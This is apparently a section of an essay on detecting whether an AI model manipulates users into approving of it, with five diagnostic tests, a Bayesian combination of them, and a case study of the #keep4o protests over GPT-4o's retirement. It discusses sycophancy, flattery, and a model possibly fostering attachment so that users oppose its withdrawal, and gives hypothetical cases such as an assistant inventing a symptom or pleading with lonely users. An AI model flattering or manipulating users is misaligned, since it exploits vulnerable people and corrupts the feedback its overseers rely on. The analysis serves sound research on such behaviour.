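Because no definition or rule settles these cases, a developer needs several kinds of evidence. Five tests follow from the arguments and experiments so far.

1. Does the answer shift when only the user's stated view changes? If so, users may be approving of their own view repeated back to them.
2. Does approval fall when users learn how the system chose the answer? A developer could truthfully tell some users that the system preferred this answer to a more critical one because similar users had rated such answers highly. Others would get an equally detailed but harmless fact about the system. A good argument should survive this news better than a trick that depends on ignorance.
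3. Do approval and outcomes diverge? If ratings rise while users' finances, health or grades stay the same or get worse, something other than those benefits is raising the ratings.
4. Is the effect concentrated in vulnerable users? A method that exploits loneliness should work best on lonely people. The developer has to measure loneliness before people start using the assistant, because the assistant might affect it. Average ratings can hide this pattern, as they would have in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.
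5. Did the developer select the model on this user's approval? Selection provides an incentive to manipulate and explains why a manipulative habit would have survived. The evidence is stronger if the assistant adapts to one person's reactions than if it learned from pooled votes.

Each test can give the wrong result in both directions.

| Test | Positive result without manipulation | Manipulation with a negative result |
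|---|---|---|
| Answer shifts with the user's view | An experienced caterer believes in the plan, which is a reason to be more confident in it | The assistant steers everyone toward the same paid upgrade, whatever they think |
| Approval falls on disclosure | Users find any mention of selection sinister and mark down a sound answer | A lonely user knows that the company designed the chatbot to plead, and still gives in |
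| Approval and outcomes diverge | The founder wanted sympathy and got it, and the company failed for other reasons | The assistant invents a symptom to frighten someone into a check-up that happens to find a real illness |
| Effect is concentrated in vulnerable users | Beginners gain the most from a good tutor | The trick exploits a weakness that nearly everyone has, such as a liking for praise |
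| Model was selected on the user's approval | Users rewarded clear and correct explanations | The model learned a con artist's methods from fiction |

Bayes' rule can combine the results. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that manipulation explains why a group of users likes a model, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a positive disclosure test is three times as likely if there has been manipulation as if there hasn't. The ratio is 2 for the tests of stated views, outcomes and vulnerability. It is only 1.5 for selection, since many harmless assistants would test positive. These figures are invented, but they show how the evidence adds up:

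odds after a positive disclosure test alone = 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, or a probability of 25%

odds after five positive tests = 1/9 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 4, or a probability of 80%

A positive result on even the strongest single test leaves manipulation unlikely, but positive results on all five make it probable. Negative results lower the probability. If the disclosure test came out negative and this halved the odds, positive results on the other four would bring the probability to only 40%.

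Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the tests are independent. They may not be, because people in a crisis might both value company more and fare worse afterward, whatever the assistant does. The outcome and vulnerability tests would then partly measure the same thing. If their combined ratio were 2.5 instead of 4, five positive results would give a probability of 71%.

A developer could estimate the ratios by running the tests on some models built to exploit simulated users and others built to teach them. If the disclosure test came out positive for 60% of the exploitative models and 20% of the teaching ones, its ratio would be 3. But the ratios depend on which models the developer counts as exploitative. A developer who thinks manipulation must be hidden would leave out the chatbot that pleads openly, and would therefore find the disclosure test more reliable than a developer who included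 it would.

### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes what followed. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever one the user had picked. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

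By then, 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still using GPT-4o every day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, although the number depends on which count of ChatGPT's total users is correct. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* (2026) reported that a petition to keep the model gathered more than 20,000 signatures.

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. In 22,879 of these, the writer gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to how OpenAI had treated it. A post could count toward two reasons.

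| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The way it talked and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| Lack of an equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Help with work or daily life, and a shared history | 11% |

These are shares of posts, not people, and the average account posted about ten times. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as the disputed one, sorted the posts.

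Users who objected to losing GPT-4o gave very different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A third had named the assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 27% of the posts expressed attachment of this kind, and about 13% described relying on the model for work. Some complaints were about performance. One user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, wrote that the new version "struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself".

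The campaign was still going in October 2026, when a supporter proposed that OpenAI release the trained model for others to run. He complained that OpenAI considered the model too outdated to keep but too valuable to give away. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes another supporter, who wrote that the campaign was not stubbornness, delusion or illness.

Others believe the model produced the attachment that people were defending. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can influence its users so strongly that they oppose its withdrawal. According to the paper, research on companion chatbots supports reading the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. OpenAI had already presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement in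 GPT-5. Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* (2026) notes that GPT-4o was also at the center of several lawsuits, some alleging wrongful death.

Grief alone doesn't support this reading, because people also grieve for friends who never manipulated them. Some of the protesters' complaints also don't depend on whether their attachment was legitimate. In Lai's sample, 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts, while the language of attachment was not significantly more common in those posts. Even a manipulated customer can reasonably object to losing a paid service without notice, but that complaint is evidence about how OpenAI treated its customers rather than about how good GPT-4o was.

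The five tests give mixed results. GPT-4o does badly on the tests of stated views and selection, because Cheng and colleagues found high rates of sycophancy in it and OpenAI had trained it on users' choices between answers. But those results don't show that the protesters liked the model for its sycophancy. The person with the creative business may have valued the model's ideas.

The public criticism of GPT-4o worked as a crude disclosure test. OpenAI had admitted in spring 2025 that an update to the model was too flattering, and the supporter who denied being deluded had clearly heard the accusation. Supporters still approved of the model, which is some evidence against hidden manipulation. The evidence is weak because people who stopped approving would have had no reason to join the campaign. General news about a model is also a weaker test than learning how it chose a particular answer.

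The lawsuits describe terrible harm, while one user in Lai's sample credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. Neither account shows what would have happened without the model. Several users said they had relied on the model when they were low, which fits both exploitation of vulnerable people and real help for those who needed it most.

OpenAI could get better evidence by separating GPT-4o's warmth from its agreement. It could invite former users to spend a month with one of two equally warm versions, without telling them which. One would endorse users' mistakes and the other would correct them. If people became just as attached to the version that corrected them, false agreement couldn't explain the attachment. They might like the warmth, though the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that warmth can also create attachment without improving well-being. If people became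 attached mainly to the version that endorsed their mistakes, the claim that the model induced the attachment would be much stronger.

The claims about work are easier to check. Writers could use GPT-4o and its successor for real projects without knowing which was which, and editors could judge the results. If the writers preferred GPT-4o only when they knew they were using it, their preference would come more from loyalty than from better ideas.

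Users' first conversations would show what they originally wanted. Someone who came looking for company and found it resembles the piano pupil. Someone who came for help with spreadsheets and a year later couldn't bear to lose Rui may have made a welcome discovery, or may have changed in a way they would once have refused. OpenAI could ask them which it was, but the same regress would apply to their answer.

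Researchers could also follow people after they lose access to a model. If former users were sleeping better and seeing more of their friends a year later, and were glad the model was gone, the attachment had probably been bad for them. If they were lonelier or less productive than similar people who still had access, they had probably lost something valuable. For a fair comparison, OpenAI would need to choose by lottery who keeps access, because people who find their own way to keep using a retired model are probably the most attached.

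Outsiders can run only part of this research. According to Wu, on February 17, 2026, OpenAI stopped offering developers the version of GPT-4o that matched the one in ChatGPT. The latest fixed version it left available dates from November 2024, before OpenAI's 2025 changes to the model.
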